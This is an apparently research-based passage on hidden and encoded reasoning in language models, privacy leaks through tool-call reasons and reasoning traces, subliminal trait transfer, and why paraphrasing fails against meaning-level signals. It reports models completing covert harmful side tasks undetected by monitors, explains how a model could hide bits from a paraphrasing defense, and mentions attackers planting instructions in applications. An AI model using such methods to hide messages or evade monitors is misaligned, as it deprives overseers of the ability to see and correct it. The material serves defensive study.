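According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed encoded reasoning in a production model. Roger and Greenblatt cite early evidence consistent with this, a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which rewording a model's reasoning made little difference to its answers on mathematics and logic problems. If the model had hidden steps in its choice of words, rewording should have removed them and lowered its accuracy.

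Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a more thorough check of the private reasoning trace. Anthropic had another Claude model paraphrase the reasoning in 11,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier stage of Opus 4.6's training. It then trained the base model (the version before any assistant training) on either the original reasoning or the paraphrases.

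If the original wording had contained useful hidden information, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse than the one trained on the original. The two scored very similarly on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that a person could probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on such problems. However, the check covered only mathematics and could miss signals that survive paraphrasing.

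The check used a version of the model from before the end of training. However, most of the reinforcement learning was already complete, and Anthropic expects that any encoded reasoning would emerge gradually. The traces were also readable throughout and used the same kind of language as the model's answers.

Anthropic's account of the training is also relevant, given what Skaf and colleagues found about penalties. The company tried to keep the content of traces from affecting the model's reward, but a technical error let it affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. This happened mostly late in training, when simulated users asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. The training of some earlier Claude models could have directly penalized unwanted content in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 had no such training, but it first learned from reasoning that earlier Claude models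 had written, so it may have inherited some of their habits.

A model's reasoning can become less revealing without using coded language. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, a low rate but higher than that of earlier models. Anthropic thinks the model either mentioned the side task in less suspicious terms or avoided mentioning it. One possible cause is the reasoning it learned from older models.

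Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic called this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The company found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. The card's table of contents lists a test of the model's control over its reasoning but no check for encoded content, although Anthropic could have reported one under another heading.

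Schulz and colleagues offer three possible reasons why encoded reasoning has not appeared in production models: training puts little pressure on reasoning traces, models have limited control over what they write in them, and encoding reasoning is hard to learn. The results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that models are gaining more of that control. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor is also a bad sign, but a model can become harder to monitor just by writing down less of its reasoning.

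These reasons apply less strongly to a justification field, because developers do train models to make visible text look good, models control that text more easily than their reasoning traces, and they can hide a message in it without reasoning in secret. The loan model normally has no motive to do so, because it has no accomplice to read the message. An attacker could give it a motive by planting instructions in a loan application.

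### Odd wording and its innocent explanations

Reasoning traces sometimes contain strange phrases, unexplained shorthand or repetition that look like a code but can have ordinary causes. When developers don't score traces, they don't reward clear prose either, so a model's style can drift. Roger and Greenblatt point out that models that learn from their own output can pick up habits that are rare in human writing. A model may also copy quirks from another model's reasoning, as Opus 4.6 could have done.

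The strange words may do nothing. Skaf and colleagues distinguish reasoning that depends on particular words from reasoning that happens inside the model while it writes. In the second case, the model benefits from the extra computation involved in writing more text, but the text contains no information it needs.

Some strange passages openly show a model's confusion. Anthropic describes episodes of "answer thrashing" during the training of Opus 4.6, in which the model's reasoning was visibly conflicted and its wording suggested distress.

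An investigator can start by changing an unusual word in the explanation and running the model again. If the answer stays the same over many trials, the word probably did not affect it. If the answer changes, the word may still be harmless shorthand that another reader can understand from context.

Odd wording is also a poor guide to real problems. The slanted summaries in the DeepMind loan experiment read like normal credit analysis, so a reviewer who looked only for strange phrases would have approved them.

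## What explanations give away by accident

A model can also reveal private information without encoding it or intending to, just by mentioning it. The sentence about the teacher's fertility clinic is an example. Each explanation a model has to write is another chance for this to happen, and some software now prompts for one every time an agent uses a tool.

### A reason argument in every tool call

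Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool publishes a schema of the arguments it accepts. The analytics companies MCPcat and PostHog offer libraries that add a justification field to that schema, a string argument called `context` in which the agent writes why it is calling the tool. MCPcat asks for 15 to 25 words in the third person, and PostHog's *Capturing agent intent* gives the same length. Both companies turn the feature on by default. Developers use the answers to learn what people want from their tools.

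Suppose a loan officer at the bank asks an agent whether the teacher could afford a $5,000 loan once her fertility treatment ends in March. If the bank's expense tool uses PostHog, the request could travel like this:

1. PostHog's library has already added `context` to the tool's schema. Its instructions tell the agent to leave out personal data and to refer to people by roles such as "the customer".
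2. The agent decides to look up the teacher's expenses and sends this call:

```
{
  "tool": "get_expense_total",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "48213",
    "context": "Checking a customer's expenses because her fertility treatment ends in March and she wants to reapply for a $5,000 loan."
  }
}
```

3. The library removes the reason and passes only the customer number to the tool, which returns a total of $61,113.
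4. The library searches the reason for email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers, US Social Security numbers and anything that looks like a password or key. It finds none.
5. It sends PostHog a record that contains the reason, the customer number and the total.

The agent followed part of the instruction by writing "a customer" instead of the teacher's name. But the customer number is in the same record, so anyone at the vendor who can match it to a person learns about her treatment. According to PostHog's *Privacy and redaction*, the search for personal data covers only the reason, because tool data often contains legitimate values in the same format. Developers can add a filter that deletes the arguments and the response, but the reason stays unless they delete that too.

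The tool did not need to know about the treatment, and the total does not reveal it. Only the added argument gave it away.

MCPcat's process is similar. According to MCPcat's *how it works*, the library extracts the reason before the tool runs and queues it for the company's servers. MCPcat suggests that developers whose tools handle personal information remind the agent to keep it out of the reason. Developers can also write a filter that runs before anything leaves their systems. The sample filter in MCPcat's *privacy & security* discards any text that contains the letters "key", but it would let the sentence about the treatment through. MCPcat then runs Microsoft Presidio, a program that detects personal data, on its own servers, when the vendor already has the text.

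### What pattern matching misses

Redaction of this kind works on information with a recognizable form, such as a card number, which has a known length, or an email address, which contains an @ sign. Mentions of a fertility treatment, a divorce or a lost job have no fixed form. PostHog acknowledges that its filter "cannot detect every secret". MCPcat lists patient IDs and medical record numbers among the things Presidio removes, but not diagnoses.

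Some words are sensitive only because of what they imply. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near his oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the name and full address of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The service needed only the city, but its operator now has good reason to think that the user has cancer. A filter for personal identifiers would not flag the hospital's name.

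### Rewriting what the agent sends

Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks that involved personal information. With an ordinary prompt, between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool did not need. When the researchers told the models to minimize such data and gave examples, the rate fell to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. All three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks when asked to email a manager about a day off. In one weather call, a model filled an argument named `context` with "cardiology appointment at 2pm".

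All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers also chose tasks that contained personal information, so agents doing other work would have less to reveal. Better evidence on tool calls from newer agents is scarce. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) report in *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* that most calls by a prototype smart home agent leaked personal or sensitive information, but they describe the test as preliminary and give no figures.

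ToolMinimize itself is a program that sits between the agent and the tool. It detects sensitive items in each call, scores them, decides which ones the tool needs, and rewrites the rest. It can delete an item, make it less specific, replace it with a dummy value or shorten it. The score, which Li and Xu call the privacy cost, is

PC = Σ S(p) × E × N(p),

where the sum runs over the sensitive items p in the call. S(p) is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E reflects how far the user can trust the recipient, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. N(p) is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and ZIP code score 3 each, so the cost is 10. After ToolMinimize replaces them with "New York, NY", the cost is zero.

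On 307 calls written by GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama-3.3-70B, the program cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%. Every rewritten call still fit the schema and kept the information Li and Xu had marked as necessary. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches that needed an address the program had removed. The true reduction in privacy cost is smaller than measured, because the measure counts only items the program detects, and its standard version finds fewer than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

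These figures cover all arguments, not just free text, which Li and Xu consider the main route for oversharing. The standard version handles free text poorly because the program scores everything in a required field as necessary. Emails and messages therefore had a privacy cost of zero before and after rewriting, even when the body mentioned a recent job loss unrelated to the task.

An optional extension addresses this by asking GPT-4o which sensitive items in the text the task needs, then deleting the others. In the researchers' own test scenarios, it removed all the unnecessary items that the program had detected in 14 emails and seven messages. On the 307 calls, it raised the reduction to between 85% and 96%. It adds about 0.8 seconds to each call.

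The standard version would have similar trouble with a reason argument. When a schema has no privacy annotations, ToolMinimize treats required arguments as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. PostHog marks its reason argument as required in four programming languages but as optional on some Python servers. The same sentence about the teacher's treatment would incur no penalty on one server, while on another the program could delete the whole reason. The extension would work better because it could remove the treatment and keep the rest of the sentence.

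### Facts that a reader can infer

Newer models rarely name a secret after being told to protect it, but they still leave clues. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a user's stored memories and had them answer routine messages, such as a request for hotel preferences. The memories pointed to one sensitive fact that the recipient did not need to know, such as diabetes or financial distress. Another model then read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the user.

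| Model, told not to overshare | Named the fact | Guesser inferred the fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The clues included a request for a refrigerator to store medication and a remark that one option "works best for my budget". To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when the memories did not contain it. Each model wrote five replies to each message, and the researchers counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away, so the leak rate for a single reply would be lower than the rates in the table.

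None of these replies to hotels and colleagues was a justification. A reason field could easily leak more. A guest can ask for a refrigerator without mentioning medication, but if an agent has to explain the request, it has to say that the guest needs to store medication.

The bank could not solve this by deleting sensitive terms from its files. Huang and colleagues removed the names of the conditions from GPT-6.1 Sol's memories but kept details such as insulin supplies. With the privacy instruction in place, the guesser was right on its first guess in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before.

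In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) tested situations closer to the loan case. Among other tasks, they asked eleven models for advice on loans, hiring and housing that did not require the person's age or ethnicity. The output revealed one of these anyway in 34.6% of the loan cases, 36.3% of the hiring cases and 14.3% of the housing cases. Across all tasks of this kind, the models named the attribute in 36% of the exposures, while in 62% a reader could work it out from other facts, such as the length of a career.

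Searching for forbidden words would catch few such cases. In the main part of the benchmark, the researchers limited how precisely a model could describe a personal attribute. A search for the exact value missed more than 80% of the violations. One model that had to conceal a special-education teacher's occupation wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs". The researchers used language models to judge what each output revealed, and these judgments differed from those of human reviewers on about one output in six, so the figures are approximate.

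A clue can also be part of the true reason for a decision. If a bank approves a loan partly because the applicant has held the same job for 31 years, stating that reason reveals roughly how old she is. Leaving it out would hide her age but make the explanation less accurate.

Even a refusal to answer can disclose something. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested whether open-weight models would protect made-up personal records. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. The model had checked the record before refusing. If half the people had a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a given person had one from 50% to 75%.

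Reason codes can leak in the same way. Suppose the bank adds a code that means "details withheld for privacy", and the model uses it mainly for applicants with large medical bills. The vendor would soon learn that the code suggests large medical bills, even though the list of codes is short and contains no medical terms.

### Private data in reasoning traces

Models repeat private data even more freely in their reasoning traces. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told eight reasoning models to replace personal details in their traces with bracketed placeholders such as "name" or "address". DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its traces, and the others in about 1% or less. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained real personal data. In most of the leaking traces the researchers examined, the model had repeated the item it was deciding whether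 to share.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests of four model families, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) attributes such leaks to models' general failure to follow instructions in their reasoning, and proposes training them to do so.

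A summary of the trace is not necessarily safer. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in the reasoning summaries that Google provides to developers. A bank that fills its justification field with such a summary could publish confidential information that the model had correctly left out of its answer.

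Private reasoning can also appear in visible text by mistake. Green and colleagues found stray reasoning in 5.6% of answers on average, and in 26.4% of the worst model's answers. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then kept reasoning in its answer and stated the age.

More reasoning can keep private data out of a model's final answer while exposing it in the reasoning trace. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that kept private data out rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studied agents that combine separate pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. Switching on reasoning lowered the leakage rate of final responses from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions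 appeared only in the trace.

A bank that stores traces for its auditors should therefore assume that they contain much of the applicant's file, and limit who can read them. Cleaning a trace before the model answers can make the answer less useful. When Green and colleagues replaced the personal data in the trace with placeholders and then let the model answer, its privacy score rose by about 3 points on average, but its score for sharing what it should share fell by about 8. A reason written after the verdict can be cleaned without affecting the verdict.

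### Rationales that restate the answer

Older research on written explanations, or rationales, used "leakage" in a different sense, to mean that a rationale gives away the answer without explaining it. An example is "We refused this application because the applicant does not qualify." A test that scores explanations by how well they help someone predict a model's answers would rate this one highly, because it states the verdict.

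In 2020 Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. A second model predicts the first model's answer from the input alone, from the input plus the rationale, and from the rationale alone. If it succeeds with only the rationale, that rationale counts as leaking. For each group, leaking and not leaking, let G be the accuracy with the input and rationale minus the accuracy with the input alone. The score is

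LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_not leaking).

Suppose 80 of 100 loan reasons leak the verdict and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 raise it from 60% to 65%. The plain average gain is 33 percentage points. The adjusted score is 22.5 points because it gives the two groups equal weight.

REV, a later measure by Hanjie Chen and colleagues, scores a rationale only on what it adds to an empty one, which just joins the question and the answer in a sentence. Neither REV nor the earlier measure tests whether the reason is true.

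These measures were meant to assess the quality of explanations, but the test that uses only the rationale is also useful for privacy. If the bank removes the verdicts from the vendor's log but leaves the reasons, the vendor can usually still tell who was refused. The bank could check this by giving a model only the reasons and asking it to guess the verdicts.

### Old reasons as training data

The bank might also use its archive of reasons to train the next version of its loan model. Developers often train models on the output of earlier ones, which can pass on more than the text appears to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this effect subliminal learning in their *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

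In their main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but plain number sequences, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of those that remained. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with computer code instead of numbers.

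Harmful behavior passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave in other ways too, and used it as the teacher. They deleted 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, while students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

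The experiment most relevant to loan reasons used reasoning traces for school math problems. The researchers discarded every trace with a wrong answer and every trace that another model found at all suspicious, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's output. The student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Some of those answers recommended murder, although nothing in the training data resembled that.

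Filtering by content failed because the trait did not depend on what the text meant. Students built on a different base model generally did not acquire the trait, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they started from the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model that only read the examples in its prompt did not acquire the trait either.

The researchers proved that a shared starting point makes some transfer almost unavoidable. The simplest case shows why. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the student's training data respond to a change in parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original parameters and takes a small step to reduce its squared error moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. To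 see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs. Otherwise, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the data are about. The proof covers only a single small step, and in practice some traits did not transfer, especially in open-weight models.

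Nobody in these experiments designed a code or tried to send a message. The bank is at risk if an old loan model has a hidden fault and the bank trains a new model from the same base on the old model's reasons. If the old model marked down applicants of one nationality, the new one might do the same even after the bank deleted every reason that mentions nationality. Cloud and colleagues did not test this kind of trait, however, or any text as short as a loan reason. Starting the new model from an unrelated base would make the transfer much less likely. The letter-writing agent reads the reasons but does not train on them, so it should not pick up the fault in this way.

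## How much hidden information survives rewriting

Paraphrasing changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, so it should destroy a signal in the choice between "little room" and "limited room". If the model instead signals by calling the teacher's margin worrying or adequate, a good paraphrase will preserve that judgment and the signal with it. A content filter on the bank's archive has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a trait that does not depend on what the text means.

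Roger and Greenblatt warned in 2023 that some choices of content would be hard to rewrite, but most of the methods they tested hid messages in wording or in irrelevant additions. Anwar and colleagues later planted signals in the meaning of a text and compared how well these survived with how well signals in its formatting and wording did.

### Six signals in a loan summary

Anwar and colleagues adapted the DeepMind loan experiment, in which a model summarizes an application and then decides from the summary alone. They reversed the original rule, so the correct answer was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. Without the applicant's nationality, a model could still be right about 70% of the time by judging the finances, compared with 50% by guessing at random.

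In the original experiment, the slant emerged from ordinary training, but Anwar and colleagues planted their signals deliberately, so they knew what to look for after rewriting. For each signal, they gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rule for writing about English and Welsh applicants differently. They kept the summaries that followed the rule and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them, leaving the rule out of the prompt. The copy also learned to make decisions from such summaries. After training, it produced the signal without instructions and decoded it correctly every time.

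Each signal carried one bit, the applicant's nationality. Two were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. In one of the meaning-level signals, the model wrote a neutral summary for an English applicant and a suspicious memo for a Welsh one. The memo included complaints about missing information, such as a credit history, that applicants were never asked for. DeepMind's model had learned a similar slant without anyone planting it.

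In the other meaning-level signal, the model interpreted the same education and occupation in opposite ways. It treated a master's degree as a sign of analytical ability in an English applicant but of overqualification in a Welsh one.

The researchers then had the Qwen model without the fine-tuning paraphrase 1,000 new summaries for each signal. They tried two prompts. In the mild one, adapted from a prompt that Anthropic had used on mathematical reasoning, they asked for plain text of about the same length, with every detail in the same order. In the aggressive one, they warned that the text might contain information hidden in first letters, synonyms, sentence lengths, punctuation, capital letters or line breaks, and told the model to choose its own words and sentence structure while preserving every fact.

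The model writes these summaries before the decision, and they are visible output rather than private reasoning traces. The results therefore apply most directly to a reason that comes before the verdict or that a second agent reads before acting.

### What the two paraphrasers removed

The table shows how often the fine-tuned model still made the correct decision from the rewritten summary. Before rewriting, it was right 100% of the time with every signal.

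| Type | Signal for English / Welsh applicants | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Headings in capitals / lowercase | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting | Numbered list / dashes | 96% | 74% |
| Wording | "Employment" / "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Wording | Active / passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning | Neutral summary / suspicious memo | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning | Favorable / unfavorable view of education and occupation | 100% | 100% |

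The mild paraphraser eliminated only the difference between active and passive sentences. The other five signals still gave the correct decision at least 84% of the time. A simple program could have removed the heading signal completely, with no risk to the facts, by putting all headings in the same case. The paraphraser usually left list formatting alone, though in one example it replaced a Welsh applicant's dashes with numbers, the mark of an English applicant. The bank should therefore standardize formatting with a program, even if it also uses a paraphraser.

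If rewriting only weakens a signal, repeating the signal can still make it useful. Suppose an attacker reads a bit correctly 84% of the time, as with the "employment" and "job" signal, and the errors are independent. If the agent sends the same bit in five loan reasons and the attacker takes the majority, the attacker will be right about 97% of the time.

The aggressive paraphraser changed much more of the text, with 68% to 84% of the adjacent word pairs in its output absent from the original. It weakened both formatting signals to around the level that the finances alone could explain, so little of either may have survived.

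The 38% result for "employment" and "job" is worse than a random guess, so the rewriting must often have reversed the signal. One example suggests how. A summary that originally used only "employment", the English mark, contained the phrase "a decade of experience in their present job" after rewriting. A reader who noticed the pattern could reverse every decision and be right 62% of the time.

Neither paraphraser weakened the meaning-level signals much. The aggressive one also replaced most of the word pairs in those summaries, but the decisions were still correct 95% and 100% of the time.

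These results also weaken the evidence from Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.6, in which a model trained on the original reasoning and one trained on paraphrased reasoning scored about the same. If a code survived the paraphrasing, both models could have learned to use it. Mathematics leaves less room than a loan summary for signals carried by meaning, but a model can still send a signal through its choice of which approach to try first, as Anwar and colleagues note.

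The test shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers trained the model on clean examples of a single code. A signal that emerged from ordinary training might be less consistent and easier for a paraphraser to disrupt.

### Why a faithful paraphrase keeps the signal

The failure on meaning-level signals follows from what a paraphraser is supposed to do. Let m(x) be the meaning of a text x, and let P(x) be its paraphrase. If the paraphraser is perfectly faithful, then

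m(P(x)) = m(x).

Now suppose a reader decodes the signal with a rule g that depends only on the meaning. Then

g(m(P(x))) = g(m(x)),

so the reader gets the same answer from the paraphrase as from the original. A paraphraser with a larger vocabulary or a better command of grammar would not change this. The bank could remove the signal only by changing what the text says or by taking the choice of content away from the model.

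One of the English applicants in the test had a master's degree, "demonstrating strong analytical ability and professional expertise". The aggressive paraphraser turned this into a graduate-level qualification that highlighted "advanced problem-solving capabilities". It changed almost every word but kept the praise, which carried the hidden information.

The equation assumes a perfect paraphraser, and both of these made errors. The signals survived because the errors mostly affected figures and job details, not the attitude toward the applicant. The aggressive prompt also told the model to preserve tone and nuance. A bank would normally want that instruction, to keep a cautious statement from becoming a confident one, but it also protects a signal carried by tone.

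Whether a change in wording changes the meaning also depends on the reader. To a loan officer, "employment" and "job" mean the same thing, but "little room to repay" and "almost no room to repay" may not, since the second sounds like a stronger reason to refuse. If a paraphraser treats that difference as meaningful, it will preserve it, and the model can send a bit through its choice of phrase. Treating the two phrases as equivalent removes the bit, but may also remove a distinction that mattered to the applicant.

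Research on watermarks has produced similar results. *PASA* (2026) tested watermarks against a paraphraser that replaced and reordered words. Methods that relied on individual word choices did much worse after paraphrasing, while one tied to the meaning of the text held up better. According to *SemTrace* (2026), some watermark evidence can survive moderate rewriting if the detector has enough text. However, a watermark detector usually only has to decide whether a watermark is present, so these results don't show that a long message would survive.

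### What aggressive rewriting damaged

The aggressive paraphraser suppressed more signals, but it also changed more facts. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 pairs of original and rewritten summaries for each signal. It judged that the mild paraphraser preserved the content of 97% of summaries overall. It judged that the aggressive one degraded 16% overall, and 24% of those with the "employment" and "job" signal, which were the most heavily rewritten. The judge was the same Qwen model that wrote the paraphrases, so these rates are approximate.

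In one error, the paraphraser described a self-employed applicant's annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, which would total almost $225,000 a year. The applicant earned $28,400 a year, and the same paraphrase correctly stated that annual earnings exceeded costs by $9,658, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction.

A program that only checked whether each number appeared in the application would have missed this error, because only the unit was wrong. The bank's check would have to match each figure with its label and time period, and recognize amounts that the aggressive paraphraser sometimes spelled out in words.

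The paraphraser also made the text vaguer by replacing exact amounts with phrases such as "more than $11,000" or leaving them out. It changed some claims about the applicant, turning 12 years of self-employment into "a decade and a half" and a full-time job into a permanent one.

To find out whether such errors affected decisions, the researchers took a model trained to decide from ordinary summaries and gave it 2,000 summaries with no planted signal, then paraphrases of the same summaries. With aggressive paraphrasing, its accuracy on applicants it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%, which could be chance, but its accuracy on applicants it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. With mild paraphrasing, both figures stayed within two points of the original.

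Accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, so a bank that tracked only overall accuracy could miss the shift toward approval. Anwar and colleagues attribute the shift to the loss of negative details, such as high expenses. If an applicant's expenses exceed her income by $11,457, the lender has a strong reason to refuse the loan, but the next agent has less reason to refuse if the paraphrase mentions only a deficit.

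Aggressive paraphrasing can also corrupt useful information, which complicates tests that use paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning. If a model trained on aggressively paraphrased traces did worse than one trained on the originals, the paraphraser might have removed a code or only damaged the useful information.

*Vaporizer* (2026), a study of attacks on watermarks, also found that heavier rewriting removes more of the watermark but makes the text less faithful to the original. The bank faces the same trade-off, although it is trying to remove a message it cannot see rather than a watermark that a developer added deliberately. It can limit the damage to a loan reason by rewriting only the prose and having a program copy the figures from the application.

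### Why the 2023 estimate was so low

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing almost always reduced hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. The loan test's 100% survival rate is compatible with that finding because each signal carried only one bit.

The 2023 formula for capacity makes the comparison exact. For a message of one bit that the reader decodes correctly with frequency f, it reduces to

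C = 1 − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[1/(1 − f)].

When f is 1, C is 1 bit. For the suspicious memos after aggressive rewriting, f is 0.95 and C is about 0.71 bits. The mild paraphraser left about 0.76 bits in the list format and 0.37 bits in the choice between "employment" and "job". These figures slightly overstate what the signals carried, because a reader could also learn something from the applicant's finances.

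The two studies tested different kinds of hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt's encoders were meant to send random messages of several bits. One method chose among 16 opening sentences, which carries 4 bits, and another had the model begin by stating an age from 0 to 63, which carries 6. Others were meant to send 30 bits. A paraphraser could drop an invented age or replace a stock opening without affecting the answer, but dropping the judgment that an applicant was overqualified would change the case against her.

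Random messages are also more fragile because every bit has to survive. The model in the loan test had only one bit to send and could repeat it in every heading, sentence or judgment. If the paraphraser changed one of them, the others could still reveal the nationality.

The two studies also gave their paraphrasers different instructions. Roger and Greenblatt's more effective version received the original question and kept only what was relevant to it, while both of Anwar and colleagues' prompts told the model to keep everything. A paraphraser with access to the application might have deleted complaints about a missing credit history, since applicants weren't asked for one. It would have been less likely to delete the comments on education, because those were interpretations of facts in the application.

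Roger and Greenblatt paraphrase with a weaker model, which helps only against codes that the model cannot decode. This approach does not help against an unfavorable description, because even a weak model can interpret the description and will preserve it.

The studies measured success differently. Roger and Greenblatt counted only messages recovered in full, so they would have missed a single surviving bit of a longer message. They measured damage by how often a judge preferred an answer to a reference answer, whereas Anwar and colleagues checked whether the facts had changed. The 8% loss of quality in 2023 and the 16% of degraded summaries in 2026 are not directly comparable.

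A text with several judgments could carry more than one bit through paraphrasing. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded summaries that commented positively or negatively on five attributes: income, loan amount, employment, education and age. If the model could choose each comment freely, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 5 bits, and a faithful paraphraser would preserve all 5 bits. But the facts would limit the choice, since a model cannot easily praise an income that barely covers the applicant's expenses. The teacher's one-sentence reason probably has room for only one or two such judgments.

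If even one hidden bit per reason survived paraphrasing, the loan model could pass an applicant's nationality to the next agent. Paraphrasing would still slow the theft of a 128-bit encryption key, because at one bit per reason the theft would take 128 loan decisions.

### Rewriting aimed at a known signal

A defender who suspects a particular meaning-level signal can try to remove it directly. Zhou and May found that signals in the kinds of reasoning steps a model writes survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in keywords. However, a paraphraser told which kind of step to remove blocked most of the messages. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Hand and Brain*, found that signals in a model's choice of strategy also survived paraphrasing. They nearly closed one such channel by having a small trusted model write the first words of each step.

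A targeted paraphraser erases a choice the suspect model has already made, so someone has to know which choice to erase. Having a trusted model decide which facts to discuss leaves the suspect model fewer choices to make. However, the trusted model must not have access to the secret, because its output could reveal it. For a loan reason, the trusted model would not be given the applicant's nationality.

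If the bank suspected a signal in comments about education, it could tell the paraphraser to state each applicant's qualifications without evaluating them. The loan model could no longer use praise for a master's degree as a code. But it might put the same signal into its comments on employment, and the bank would have to find it there separately.

The paraphraser also has to keep some judgments. If the bank refused the teacher because her margin was too small, the letter has to include that judgment to explain the refusal. The bank can safely remove only opinions that had no legitimate role in the decision, and it cannot identify those without knowing how the model decided.

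A defense that works against an existing code may not work against agents that can learn a new one. Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing disrupted communication between agents that had already developed a code, but agents whose messages were paraphrased from the start still learned to communicate secretly. The reader in the six-signal loan test trained only on original summaries, so it had no chance to adapt to paraphrasing. A reader trained on paraphrases might recover more from the formatting and wording signals than the table shows.

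## Detecting hidden information when the encoding is unknown

If the bank suspects that comments on education carry a signal, it can tell a paraphraser to remove them. But usually it would have only an archive of ordinary-looking reasons for loan decisions and no idea which choices, if any, form a code. It can then search the text for signs of a code, or measure what the text enables a particular reader to do.

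### Comparing a text with innocent text

In the traditional statistical method, an analyst collects texts known to contain no hidden information, measures features such as word frequencies, and checks whether a suspect text departs from the usual pattern. This fails for models' explanations because nobody has a sample that is certain to contain no hidden information, as Anwar and colleagues argue about reasoning traces. The bank could use its loan model's past explanations, but if the model had been hiding applicants' nationality in them all along, the signal would be part of what the bank treats as normal.

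Detectors trained on examples need both innocent texts and texts that contain known hidden messages. Dimgba and Williams note that the accuracy of these detectors depends on which encodings were in the training data, and that it drops when the new text differs from the training text. Tools that recognize AI-written text are no substitute, because the bank already knows that a model wrote its loan reasons. It needs to distinguish the model's ordinary output from the same model's output with a hidden message.

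Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if hidden messages are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 written reasons for loan decisions contains a hidden message, and the detector catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the reasons without one. Out of 10,000 reasons, it would catch nine of the ten messages and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in ten would be correct.

Some codes leave no statistical trace. Anwar and colleagues point out that schemes that are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense now work in practice. A sender can also hide a message without altering any text. For example, the loan model could draft several ordinary reasons and submit the one whose wording happens to match the message.

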